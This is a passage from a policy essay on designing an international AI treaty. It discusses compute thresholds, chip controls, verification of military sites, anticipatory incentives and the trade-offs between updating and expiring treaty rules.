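Moving would be much harder for a frontier developer than for a stem-cell laboratory, because the developer needs thousands of chips and a large supply of electricity. Countries in the agreement could refuse to sell chips to non-members. This wouldn't stop a military that already has enough chips, and the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence.

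Governments might be more willing to include military sites if verification revealed no model secrets. China objects to checks that would expose model weights, and a defence ministry would presumably object even more. A check could report only whether a site had carried out a training run above the limit. But inspectors would not learn what the model could do, so a dangerous project below the limit could pass.

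Expecting a rule can also lead people to speed up the activity it would restrict. In the United States, a landowner may have to stop logging if an endangered bird settles on the land. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found in 2003 that landowners in North Carolina who were closer to colonies of an endangered woodpecker were more likely to cut down their pines, and to cut them at a younger age. An AI developer that expects a ban on large training runs next year has a similar reason to start one now.

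Negotiators could remove this incentive by applying the limits to any model trained after a date before the talks began. But that would penalise companies for work that was legal when they did it, and some governments might refuse to join on those terms.

### Rules that measure the wrong thing

Global rules become rigid when lawmakers choose a measurable proxy for danger, such as training compute. Developers then find ways to produce dangerous abilities with less compute, while harmless products start to exceed the limit. By the time the problem is obvious, some members benefit from the old rule and oppose changing it.

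Chesterman gives the example of a 1984 American computer-fraud law that, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with their spouse. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic saw a high risk that early AI laws would create pointless requirements and miss the most important dangers, so it supported transparency rules first.

A fixed compute threshold can become both too strict and too lax. If the compute used for frontier models doubles every six months, a threshold set at the frontier will be about 1% of the compute used at the frontier in a little over three years, and may cover many ordinary products. Meanwhile, better algorithms could make a new model just below the threshold more dangerous than the models lawmakers originally wanted to control.

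Rost describes how the FDA, the American medicines regulator, uses "predetermined change control plans" to regulate medical AI devices that change after they go into use. An AI treaty could likewise include an agreed procedure for updating its threshold, as the ozone treaty does for its phase-out schedules. Members would give up some control, because a future update might bind them to a limit they would not have agreed to.

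Expiry dates would force members to reconsider a rule, but they could also end a good one. If a treaty needs renewal every year and each renewal has a 95% chance of success, the treaty has only a 60% chance of lasting ten years. Any member whose vote is essential could demand concessions at each renewal.

It would be safer to let only the threshold expire and keep the inspections and the duty to obey a limit in force. A stricter temporary threshold could apply until members agreed on a new one. This would give countries that wanted a looser limit a reason to negotiate quickly, but it would also encourage countries that preferred the temporary one to stall.
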